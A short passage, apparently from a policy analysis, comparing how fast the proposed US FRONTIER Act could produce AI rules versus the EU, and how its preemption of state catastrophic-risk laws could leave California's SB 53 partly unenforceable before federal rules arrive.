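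Even so, the US could still finish faster than the EU. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its three main sets of rules, including those on licensing evaluators. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those rules would be due at the end of that year, about 17 months after the bill's introduction and a third of the time the EU took. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would still grow about 19-fold over those 17 months. Officials might also miss the deadline, as Europe's standards bodies missed theirs.

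The bill would also stop states from enforcing new duties of their own on catastrophic risk, and SB 53 is one of the laws it targets. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, California could lose parts of a working law at least six months before the federal government finishes the rules meant to replace it.
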